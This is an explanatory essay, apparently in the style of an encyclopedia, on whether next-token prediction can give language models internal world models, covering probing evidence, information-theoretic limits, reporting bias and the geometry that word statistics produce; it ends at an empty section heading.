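# Can next-token training give a language model an internal world model? The two conditions and the evidence

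## The argument and its two conditions

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting the network until its probabilities fit a huge body of existing text. In the basic recipe, the network receives only text, without images or labels marking which sentences are true. Since about 2020, researchers have argued over whether this training can give the network a *world model*, an internal representation of the things that the text describes and how they change, which the network uses to make its predictions. The argument that it can depends on two conditions. Text must carry enough information about the world, and training must favour using that information strongly enough, and for long enough, that the network learns to use it.

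### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and predicts *tokens*, which are usually words or parts of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, a network design from 2017 that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains in plain terms. Given the text "The cat sat on the", a transformer first turns each token into a long list of numbers that carries information about that token alone. A stack of layers then updates the lists. In each layer, self-attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each list, so that the list for "sat" comes to reflect that "cat" stood just before it. A small feed-forward network then transforms each list further. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. The model uses the list at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, with a fairly high one for "mat" and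 a very low one for "aardvark". To write text, a program picks a likely token, appends it and runs the model again.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the fixed numbers that govern these computations. The measure of error is the *loss*, the average negative log probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T it is

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

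If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.25 and "mat" comes next, that token adds −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39 to the sum; at a probability of 0.5, it would add only 0.69. The gradient descent algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to more text. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) puts the supply of internet text at around 10¹³ tokens.

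The formula doesn't refer to truth or to the state of anything outside the text. Goldstein and Levinstein list the lack of "direct pressure to represent the world" among the obvious reasons for scepticism. Any such pressure would have to be indirect, arising because representing the world makes the next token easier to predict.

This long phase of next-token prediction is called *pretraining*. In the later phases, called *post-training*, developers adjust the model with instructions, human ratings or rewards. In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, told NVIDIA's Jensen Huang that pretraining supplies the knowledge and the later stage only communicates what the developers want the network to be (Sutskever, 2023, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*). But in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025),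 Sutskever passed on reports that companies were by then using more computing power for reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, than for pretraining. A world model inside a finished chatbot could therefore come partly from either phase, but the argument here is about pretraining alone.

### Three grades of world model

The term "world model" was used earlier in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by collecting rewards. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) split an agent into a large network that learned a compressed representation of a game environment and a small controller that learned to play using it. That agent had a world model because its designers built one in. Language models are not designed this way, so researchers have to look for a world model inside them, and must first say what would count as one. There is still no agreement on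 that, and Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) called the concept "loosely defined" in October 2026. Distinguishing three grades of world model makes much of the disagreement easier to follow.

The weakest grade is a **readable state**: someone with access to the activations can work out from them how things stand in the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give this a precise form. Cut the network at some middle layer, so that a first part f₁ turns the input into activations and a second part f₂ turns activations into output. The input itself comes from a world w by way of some process of observation α, such as people watching events and writing them down. The activations contain a model of the world if there is a simple function g that reads off them what a simple description φ would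 give if applied to the world directly:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The function g has to be simple because an unrestricted function could read practically anything off practically any network. Li and colleagues add two further conditions to rule out trivial successes. The model has to be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function could read the same state directly from the input. It also has to be *emergent*, meaning that the state can't be simply read from the output either. The second condition excludes unsurprising cases, such as a network trained to label the mood of reviews containing information about mood.

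A **used state** is one that the network also relies on for its predictions. The classic example is the "sentiment neuron", which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2017. They trained a small network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without showing it the star ratings (Andreas 2022, *Language Models as Agent Models*). One of its 4,096 neurons predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. When the researchers held that neuron at one extreme, the network wrote favourable reviews, and at the other extreme it wrote hostile ones. The neuron determines the mood of the review but not which character comes next, so Li and colleagues count it as a causal but incomplete world model. They doubt that anyone will ever find a complete one inside ChatGPT, and they speculate that general-purpose systems have at most *local* world models, which work for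 some kinds of input but not others.

The most demanding grade is a **general model**, which represents states and how they change, and still gives right answers out of distribution, in situations unlike those in training. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions for later work, so their definition does not require a general model. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by Melanie Mitchell, describes a ranking proposed by Jacob Andreas that helps show what their definition leaves out. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. Above it is a map of the solar system, which can show which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where Mercury will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Mitchell placed the geometry that arises from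 word statistics among the maps, and the tracking of who does what in a story among the orreries. She knew of little evidence for anything like a detailed simulator.

Good predictions alone don't establish any of these grades. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses perfectly from a table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that such a program had a model of the game.

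### Probes and interventions

The standard tool for finding a readable state is a *probe*. Researchers freeze the language model, run it on texts for which they know the true world state, record the activations, and train a small classifier or regression to predict the state from them. Then they test the probe on new texts. The probe is usually linear, little more than a weighted sum. Andreas (2024) explains in the lecture *Language Models as World Models* that a powerful probe might work out the state by itself, in which case its success would not be evidence that the language model represents the state.

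Probe scores can only be interpreted against a baseline. In one experiment from Andreas's lecture, the texts were instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. The probe recovered the exact state of about 75% of the objects, but a baseline that assumes no beaker ever changes gets 63% right.

Li and colleagues describe two ways a probe can mislead even when it beats its baseline by a wide margin. First, the state may already have been in the data. Counts of which words appear near which others contain a rough linear picture of some facts about the world, so finding that picture inside a network need not mean the network did anything to produce it. One control is to replace the trained layers with a random function and see whether a probe does equally well. Second, activations have thousands of dimensions, so some weighted sum of them will often match some feature of the world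 by luck or as a by-product, and the later layers may never use it.

An *intervention* deals with this second problem. Researchers edit the activations so that they encode a different world state, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the predictions change to match that state.

A toy experiment in Andreas's 2022 paper uses both a probe and an intervention, and the intervention gives much stronger evidence. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict them. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth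 token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. But a linear classifier could do the same by counting A-only and B-only propositions in the raw text, so by the standard of Li and colleagues, the probe gives no evidence that the network *learned* the author's type. For the intervention, Andreas set the network's starting state to the average of its states on A-type articles. The network then produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Without the intervention, it had produced articles consistent with an A-type author only 31% of the time.

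### The premises and the gap between them

The encyclopedia also shows why anyone would expect prediction to lead to hidden facts. No article names its author, yet the author's type determines which propositions can follow, and a network that has worked out the type will predict better than one that hasn't. The general argument extends this from three types of author to the world at large:

1. Text carries enough information about the world for a learner with nothing else to recover a good deal of the world's state.
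2. Lowering the loss eventually requires using that information, and training goes on long enough to reach that point.
3. So the model comes to represent the world.

Put this way, the argument is missing two conditions. The network must be able to compute the solution that represents the world, and gradient descent must find that solution instead of another that predicts the training text about as well and so has about the same loss. One alternative is a look-up table, though for ordinary text it would have to be impossibly large. A more serious alternative is a large collection of partial rules, each of which works often enough to be useful. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that such "bags of heuristics" are the more likely product of next-token prediction. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) describes the empirical findings as mixed and offers what it calls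 the first theoretical results.

Even if every step of the argument held, it would support some grades of world model more strongly than others. The loss depends only on predictions about the kind of text that occurs in training. This gives a reason to expect a used state, at least where the text depends on one. It gives much less reason to expect a general model, because a representation that fails only in situations absent from the training text doesn't increase the loss. The argument also doesn't imply that a linear probe can read the state from the activations, so a failed probe doesn't refute the argument.

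### Who made the argument and who rejected it

Leo Gao set out the argument in *Building AGI Using Language Models* (August 2020), a few months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Gao started from the premise that natural language encodes information about the entire world, whereas the training data of a chess or Go program covers only a board. Gao then reasoned that once a model has mastered grammar and basic coherence, it can lower its loss further only by developing a world model. Gao wrote that the assumption "most likely to be wrong" was that larger models would develop better world models, and that "nobody knows" how close to the lowest possible loss a model must come.

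In a 2022 paper, Andreas made a narrower claim, focused more on the people who write text than on the world around them: models of the time *sometimes* infer *partial* representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions. By the 2024 lecture, Andreas had extended the idea to the situations a text describes. Andreas argued that inferring the underlying state, simulating how it changes and describing the result is a good way to generate text, and "maybe the only way" to do so really reliably.

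Sutskever gave the argument its best-known wording in the 2023 interview, saying that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network that compresses it well learns something of the process that produced it. The more accurate the network's predictions, the more faithfully it learns that process. Sutskever's example was a detective novel that breaks off just before the detective names the culprit, and Sutskever suggested that a reader has to have understood the plot to predict the name. The example is good but imperfect, because a reader who knows only that culprits in such books tend to be the least suspected guest will beat chance without following the clues. In the 2025 interview Sutskever still described pretraining data as the world "projected by people onto text", but added that the resulting models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Both statements can be true if pretraining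 produces something less than a general model.

The best-known objections are to the first premise. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They argue that a system that sees only the expressions cannot learn this relation, however much text it gets, and illustrate the point with an octopus that eavesdrops on a telegraph cable. Their argument is about meaning, which is not quite the same as a world model. Showing that a network tracks and uses the contents of every beaker in a story would not show that it connects the word "beaker" to beakers.

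Browning and LeCun (2022), in *AI and the limits of language*, concede more but still reject the conclusion. They allow that guessing the next word forces a system to pick up real skills, such as explaining a joke or solving a word problem, and that this amounts to "some genuine understanding". But they think language conveys some things poorly, such as irregular shapes, the motion of objects or the movements of a surfer. They argue that more training can't extract what was never in the text, so a system that learns only from language will always fall well short of people, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". Their claim that language models can remember only about a paragraph is outdated. Two years later, Andreas's lecture mentioned conversations that stayed mostly coherent for hours. But their argument about what language can convey doesn't depend on that claim.

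Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has also objected that language models predict tokens, not states of the world. Dubois replies that this confuses the interface with the representation, because tokens are the model's input and output, and any world state would be in the activations between them. This is a fair reply about where researchers should look, but it doesn't establish what they will find.

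*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) found researchers in natural language processing almost evenly divided over whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. The survey ran in May and June 2022 and closed five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that such a model could understand language, and respondents had on average guessed that 49% would. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other sensory data. In the United States, 61% of respondents accepted the text-only statement, against 31% in Europe. The results rest on 327 people, about 5% of the active authors the survey was meant to represent, and researchers in the United States were heavily over-represented. The survey also deliberately left "understand"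 undefined, so two respondents who expected the same thing to happen inside a network could have given opposite answers.

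## How much of the world text can determine in principle

The first condition is a claim about information, so we can examine it without considering any particular network. If two different states of the world would have led people to write exactly the same text, a model can't learn which one is real from any amount of training on that text, though a good enough learner could if the text would have differed.

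### The octopus

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus, which is very good at statistical patterns but can't see either island, taps the cable and learns to predict the second speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. But when the first speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only reuse the second speaker's replies to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks and the first speaker begs for a way to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

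Bender and Koller describe the islanders' messages as "a projection of their communicative intents" and call it hopeless to reconstruct the intents from the messages alone. Three years later, Sutskever also used the word "projection", but to express the opposite expectation.

But to have a world model, the octopus would only need to know how ropes, sticks and bears behave, not how to pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Text might well supply that knowledge, though these two islanders never discussed it. Bender and Koller themselves allow that BERT, a language model of the time, had probably learned "something about meaning", though they call what it learned a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. So part of the dispute is about how much text can convey about the world, which information theory can quantify.

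### A ceiling for single utterances

In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (August 2026) calculated how well anyone could work out what a speaker meant from the words alone. They use the meaning the speaker intends (M), the utterance (U), and the context (C), which covers everything else, including who is speaking, where they are, and what they said before. For example, the word "slab" refers to a slab, but a builder who shouts "Slab!" on a building site means that somebody should bring one.

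Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance splits into two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that this is small, because people usually understand each other. The second part is the information about the meaning that the context adds to the utterance, which a system that sees only the utterance lacks.

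A network's activations can't contain more information about the meaning than the utterance from which the network computed them. Fano's inequality, a standard result that links uncertainty to error rates, then gives a ceiling on the probability p of recovering the right meaning:

p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(|M| − 1)

Here |M| is the number of possible meanings and H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Since p appears on both sides, one solves for it numerically. Suppose there are five possible meanings and the utterance leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Then log₂(|M| − 1) = 2, and the largest p that satisfies the inequality is about 0.694. A decoder, which is a procedure for guessing the meaning from the activations, can therefore be right at most about 69% of the time, however much text or computing power went into it.

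Even 69% accuracy is possible only in the most favourable case, where one meaning has a probability of 69.4% and the other four share the rest equally. If the utterance leaves three meanings with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the uncertainty is also 1.5 bits, but the best guess is right only half the time.

Cheng and Cotterell then compared the ceiling with what networks achieve. The ceiling is already proved, so the comparison serves to show how much room it leaves. They first built six artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols had a fixed meaning, and the other five could be decoded only with the context. By changing how often speakers used each kind of symbol, they varied the information in the utterance from zero to the full 3.3 bits. Small networks that saw the symbols without the contexts stayed below the ceiling in every language.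 But the ceiling is fairly loose. In the language where speakers use a fixed symbol 60% of the time, the formula allows a score of about 80%, while the best possible score is 64%, because a guess on the remaining 40% is right one time in ten.

The test on real language used Mandarin, whose speakers often drop a pronoun that the listener can infer, as in "Have chewing gum?" The data were 904,996 television subtitles with exactly one pronoun each, which the speaker had left out in 20.3% of cases. The task was to identify the right pronoun out of twelve. A simple rule, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", gets 85% right. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was 93 or 94% (the paper gives both figures). Cheng and Cotterell trained decoders on the activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three of which had also learned from images, and none did much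 better than the simple rule. However, the paper counts only 13 forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun. A ceiling based on those forms would ignore any hints that the other words in a sentence give about the missing person.

In the third test, a speaker looked at three colour chips and described one of them, for example as "Darkish red", so that a listener could click on it. Decoders then had to locate the colour from the description alone, using data from 38,975 successful rounds. A guess counted as correct if it fell within 0.2 of the true colour, in a colour space that runs from 0 to 1 along each of three axes. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was 70%, and all six models scored below it. This ceiling is less reliable than the one for a fixed list of meanings. Cheng and Cotterell calculate it by dividing the colour space into regions and reasoning that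 a close enough guess must fall in the right region. But if the true colour is near a border, a close guess can still fall on the wrong side, so the calculated ceiling can be too low.

### From one utterance to a corpus

All three tests gave the decoder one short utterance at a time. Cheng and Cotterell define context to include the earlier conversation, and a language model processing a long document has much of it as input. Cheng and Cotterell leave that case to later work.

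There is a bigger gap between their theorem and the argument about world models. The theorem concerns what one speaker meant on one occasion, whereas a corpus contains many utterances about the same world. If W is some fact and U₁, …, Uₙ are utterances that bear on it, then

H(W | U₁, …, Uₙ) ≤ H(W | U₁)

On average, more text can reduce uncertainty about W but can't increase it. Suppose W is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and each statement about it is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of eleven statements is then right 92% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right more than 99.99% of the time. A subtitle with a missing pronoun may stay ambiguous however many other subtitles a model has read, but enough text settles where Paris is. Researchers have measured traces of geography and colour in ordinary text.

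The calculation depends on the errors being independent. If everyone repeats the same mistake, 101 statements are worth no more than one.

### What a perfect learner could get from assertions

In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub without ever seeing a program run. They argued that it could not learn to execute a program. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, in which programmers write down what a piece of code should produce. Bender and Koller replied that only a learner designed to recognise and interpret the tests could use them, and that this would already be partial grounding, their term for some connection to something outside the text.

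Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out the most that assertions of this kind could achieve. They imagined a learner that can query an oracle about whether two expressions have the same value at a given place in a program. After finitely many queries, the learner must turn each expression into a representation. A second program, without access to the oracle, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value.

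If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic, the learner always succeeds. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one that the oracle confirms is equal to the expression. It then represents the expression by that string's position in the order. "2+6" and "4+4" lead to the same string, so they get the same number.

The guarantee fails once the value of an expression can depend on its surroundings. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of short Python programs with a function that checks whether a number n is smaller than a secret number, which may be infinite. The learner has to work out when calling this function gives the same result as writing "True". It can ask about n = 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000. If the results match every time, the secret number may be infinite or may be just above the largest n it has tried,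 and the learner can't determine which from any finite number of questions.

This result concerns perfect knowledge of infinitely many cases. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find the secret number by repeated halving, which takes about twenty questions for a limit of a million. Without a limit, a learner that could run the programs would be no better off, because each run also tests only one value of n. So the proof has more to do with finite evidence than with the difference between text and the world. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claim about natural language, though they expect it to be harder to learn than code.

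### What an ideal language model would contain

A language model learns how often people say things, in addition to getting a set of true assertions. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, showed that these frequencies can contain information about logical relations between sentences, such as entailment. Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every possible world where x is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat".

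They begin with very unrealistic speakers, who choose at random among all the sentences they believe to be true. Write p(xy) for the probability that a text starts with x followed by y. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

A speaker who has just said x believes it, and so could always repeat it. If y follows from x, the speaker could equally well say y, so y is as likely to come next as a repetition of x. If y can be false while x is true, some speakers who say x will never go on to say y, so y is less likely to come next than a repetition of x.

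Real people don't talk like this, so Merrill and colleagues moved on to speakers who follow principles set out by the philosopher Paul Grice. Such speakers want to tell the listener something new and to keep it short. With $ for the end of a text, the test becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The listener learns nothing new from y on either side, because x already implied it on the left and the speaker has just said it on the right. According to a later correction, the test can also give a false positive for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

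Applying the test by counting sentences would require an enormous corpus. Merrill and colleagues estimate that it takes around 10¹⁰ sentences, about the size of GPT-3's training data, for four-word sentences, and around 10¹⁷, or ten million times as many, for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that the models of 2022 did so accurately enough for the test.

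Two years later, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On four general collections of sentence pairs, the test separated entailed sentences from the rest better than chance, and it worked better with models that predicted text more accurately. But the direction was the opposite of what the theory predicts. The theory says people avoid saying what they have already implied, yet the models tended to give entailed sentences higher scores than others.

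The likely explanation is that people repeat themselves more than Grice's principles allow. In samples of books, news, reviews and other web text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. By a cautious estimate, a strictly Gricean speaker would produce such a sentence at most once in about 20,000 sentences. People sum up, draw conclusions and repeat things for emphasis. One reviewer, for example, complained about a lemon in a beer and then added "Not an orange- a lemon." For sentences built on "and" or "or", though, the test worked better in its original direction, and Merrill and colleagues cannot fully explain the difference.

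The text therefore contains information about entailment, even though the theory of how it got there was wrong. That error matters less for a language model than for researchers, because a model only has to fit the way people write, whereas a researcher who wants to extract the meaning needs to know how people's writing habits relate to it.

### When one corpus fits several worlds

Entailment relates sentences to each other, and even a complete record of which sentences entail which might fit more than one world. Suppose a corpus gives the distances between all the towns in a country but never mentions a compass direction. The corpus fits the real map and its mirror image equally well.

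In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Merrill and colleagues show that disagreement between authors can have a similar effect. Suppose the oracle now treats two claims as equivalent whenever at least one author would. If there are two authors and both reject both claims, the oracle answers yes. If the second author instead accepts one claim and rejects the other, the oracle still answers yes, because the first author still rejects both. In this second case, somebody believes one of the claims and nobody believes the other, but even infinitely many answers of this kind can't distinguish it from the first.

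One reply is that this oracle leaves out how many authors agree, which affects how often claims appear in a corpus. The 2022 paper by Merrill and colleagues gives a general theorem about frequencies. Suppose that whenever two accounts of what a language's sentences mean disagree about which sentences entail which, they also imply different probabilities for at least one text. Then the probabilities in an ideal language model are enough to determine entailment. Merrill and colleagues consider this condition easy to accept, since meaning obviously influences what people say. That reason isn't quite enough, because the theorem requires every such difference in meaning to affect the probability of some text. The theorem also shows only that a way of extracting entailment exists. It doesn't provide one or show that a computer could carry it out.

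If two worlds would produce the same texts equally often, as with the mirror-image maps, the text contains no evidence for one over the other. A network could represent either map and predict the next token equally well. This ambiguity limits what a model can learn from text, but it doesn't count against the idea that prediction leads to some kind of map.

### What people leave unsaid

People seldom mention what everyone already knows. In Bender and Koller's example, hardly anyone says that dogs have four legs, because almost all dogs do. Gordon and Van Durme studied this mismatch between text and reality, known as *reporting bias*, in 2013. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats one of their examples, that the news mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. Reporting bias is a more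 serious problem than random error because writers all depart from reality in the same direction, so more text doesn't average it out.

*The World of an Octopus* (2021) collected people's answers about the colours of objects, which provided a standard that didn't come from text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) used these answers in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* to test language models on 521 objects and eleven colours. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more frequent than "yellow banana". The colour that most often comes before an object's name is the right answer for only 36.3% of the objects, and small models such as GPT-2 did about as badly.

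Much larger models did a lot better. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, got 64.9% right after seeing five examples. Reporting bias should reduce accuracy most for objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots, because people have the least reason to mention that colour. For these objects, the word counts scored 43.9%, PaLM 80.8% and GPT-3 82.3%. Between the smallest and the largest version of PaLM, agreement with people's judgements rose while agreement with the word counts fell slightly.

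The large models may not have inferred colours that nobody had written down. The counts covered only phrases of two or three words, and Liu and colleagues note that longer passages may describe an object's usual colour. But the result does show that text as a whole can contain information that biased simple counts miss. Reporting bias also has regular causes, so a learner that picks up on them can partly correct for it. For example, a writer who mentions that a banana is green probably does so because most ripe bananas are not.

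Even the indirect traces that some facts leave in text may be too faint to learn from. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals fit the inadequate information about colour in what sighted people say. Blind people can't fill this gap from language, even though they have plenty of other experience of the world and know why others talk as they do. Models trained on images as well as text do better on such visual facts.

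## Space, time and perception in the statistics of text

Text can strongly reflect facts that few sentences state. For example, people tend to mention nearby places together, so text roughly indicates where places are. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed this in *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009). They measured how similar the contexts of the 50 largest US cities were in newspaper text, then arranged the cities so that those with similar contexts lay close together. The resulting positions correlated with the cities' real latitudes and longitudes.

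Models trained only on text also capture some of the relations between colours, such as orange lying between red and yellow. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how such models represent colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours. The two matched significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. A mathematical account of why such patterns appear has existed since 2026.

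### From word counts to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from *co-occurrence statistics*, which record how often pairs of words appear near each other. They took the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia and counted pairs up to 16 words apart, giving closer pairs more weight. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of all nearby pairs that consist of words i and j, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. If words fell at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M records how far each pair departs from this:

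Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

M is 0 for a pair that occurs as often as expected by chance, 2/3 for a pair that occurs twice as often, and −2/3 for one that occurs half as often. For most purposes M is close to log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), a standard measure of association called pointwise mutual information.

The next step uses *word embeddings*, which are older and much simpler than transformers. An embedding gives each word a list of numbers that stays the same in every sentence. Methods such as word2vec, from 2013, adjust these lists so that words that often appear together get similar ones. Earlier work had shown that word2vec in effect finds the leading eigenvectors of M. Multiplying an eigenvector by M only rescales it, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue λ. Each eigenvector contains one number for every word, and multiplying that number by √λ gives one of the word's coordinates. The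 leading eigenvectors and their eigenvalues therefore determine how the words are arranged.

This generally takes a computer, but one assumption makes it possible by hand. Karkada and colleagues assume that, after adjusting for each word's frequency, how often two words occur together depends only on the distance in time or space between the things they name. January would then be as strongly associated with February as June is with July. In Wikipedia this is roughly true of months and years, and the association weakens roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

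Now number the months m = 0 to 11, and write C(d) for the entry of M that belongs to two months d steps apart. The calendar wraps around, so C(d) = C(12 − d). Take a wave that completes k cycles a year, cos(2πkm/12), and multiply it by the matrix. The result for month m is

Σ C(d) · cos(2πk(m + d)/12) = λₖ · cos(2πkm/12), where λₖ = Σ C(d) · cos(2πkd/12)

and both sums run over d = 0 to 11. The month d steps ahead and the month d steps behind have the same weight, so their sine terms cancel and the original wave comes back, only rescaled. The wave is therefore an eigenvector. The same calculation works for the sine wave, with the same λₖ, so for k = 1 to 5 the eigenvectors come in pairs.

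The slowest wave usually has the largest eigenvalue. With one cycle a year, neighbouring months have similar values, and since they also have the largest weights, their contributions add up. In faster waves they partly cancel. Leaving aside a constant that is the same for all twelve months, the two leading coordinates of month m are

√(λ₁/6) · (cos 30°m, sin 30°m)

The months lie on a circle, with January at 0°, April at 90°, July at 180° and October at 270°. December is at 330°, next to January, although nothing in the calculation refers to the Earth's orbit or the weather.

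Real word counts come close to this symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the calculation on 17 million words of Wikipedia. Perfect symmetry would make the two leading eigenvalues equal, but they were 2.17 and 1.59, so the circle is somewhat flattened. The next two eigenvectors, which complete two cycles a year, had eigenvalues of 0.88 and 0.76 and bend the ring into a saddle shape. "May" appeared about six times as often as the other months, mostly as a verb, so Storan and colleagues discarded the uses that didn't look like dates.

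### From waves to maps and timelines

Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve instead of a circle. Karkada and colleagues found small kinks in this curve at the two world wars, because Wikipedia's many articles about those years break the symmetry. The US states are spread unevenly over two dimensions, which rules out a simple formula. Karkada and colleagues therefore numerically computed the eigenvectors of a matrix in which the association between two states depends only on the distance between their centres. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map. Similar patterns appear in word embeddings from Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters.

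Waves also explain why a linear probe can read off a date or a latitude. Such a probe is only a weighted sum, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. On the interval from −1 to 1, for example,

x = (2/π) · (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The first few waves give a rough estimate of x, and each additional wave improves it. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of coordinates the probe can use. This would explain an earlier result by Gurnee and Tegmark, who used probes to recover places and dates from language models with relatively few coordinates.

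The theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones. As a result, the theory usually predicts the absolute sizes of the waves poorly, though it predicts their frequencies and relative sizes well. The proofs cover only word embeddings, and the evidence that the theory extends to transformers is that the predicted shapes appear in them.

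### Why the circle survives without the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from sentences that mention two months. They set all 144 entries for pairs of months in the matrix to zero, the value for words that appear near each other exactly as often as chance predicts. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the matrix rather than the text. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the whole edited matrix. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their embeddings closely matched the erased entries.

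The information was still present in how often the months appear near other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". Many words vary with the season like this, so the time of year affects a large part of the matrix. In the mathematical model, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only the 144 entries, so the edit hardly matters when there are enough seasonal words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order. As expected, the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore the order, because their use does not depend on the season.

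Compression is essential to this. Embeddings with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the edited entries, including the zeros. With only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the embeddings keep the patterns that many words share. One such pattern is the time of year, a hidden variable that is not itself a word in the matrix. Even this very simple method recovers it by compressing text.

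### What a map inside a model is evidence for

This supports the claim that text carries enough information about the world. Word counts contain the order of the months and the rough layout of a country, with so much redundancy that deleting the most direct evidence barely matters.

The same result is a reason for caution about the claim that large language models have rich world models. Word2vec would have produced much the same circle of months or map of states that a researcher finds in a transformer's activations. The map is a readable state, but an embedding has one fixed list of numbers for "Paris", so it can't represent whether a character in a story has just arrived there or left. A model with a detailed understanding of geography would presumably contain such a map too, so finding one doesn't help much to distinguish that model from one that has only what word2vec has. A fairer test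 would compare the probe's accuracy with that of a probe on embeddings made from the same text, or look for facts that change with the context.

Karkada and colleagues give a small example of how context changes a representation. When they gave Gemma 2 2B only the name of each month, "May" lay off the circle in every layer. When they wrote "The month of the year is May", it moved towards its proper place over successive layers, which a fixed embedding cannot do. They also found patterns unrelated to geography. The strongest pattern in Gemma's representations of the states separated two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from one-token names, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

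### Chords and stars

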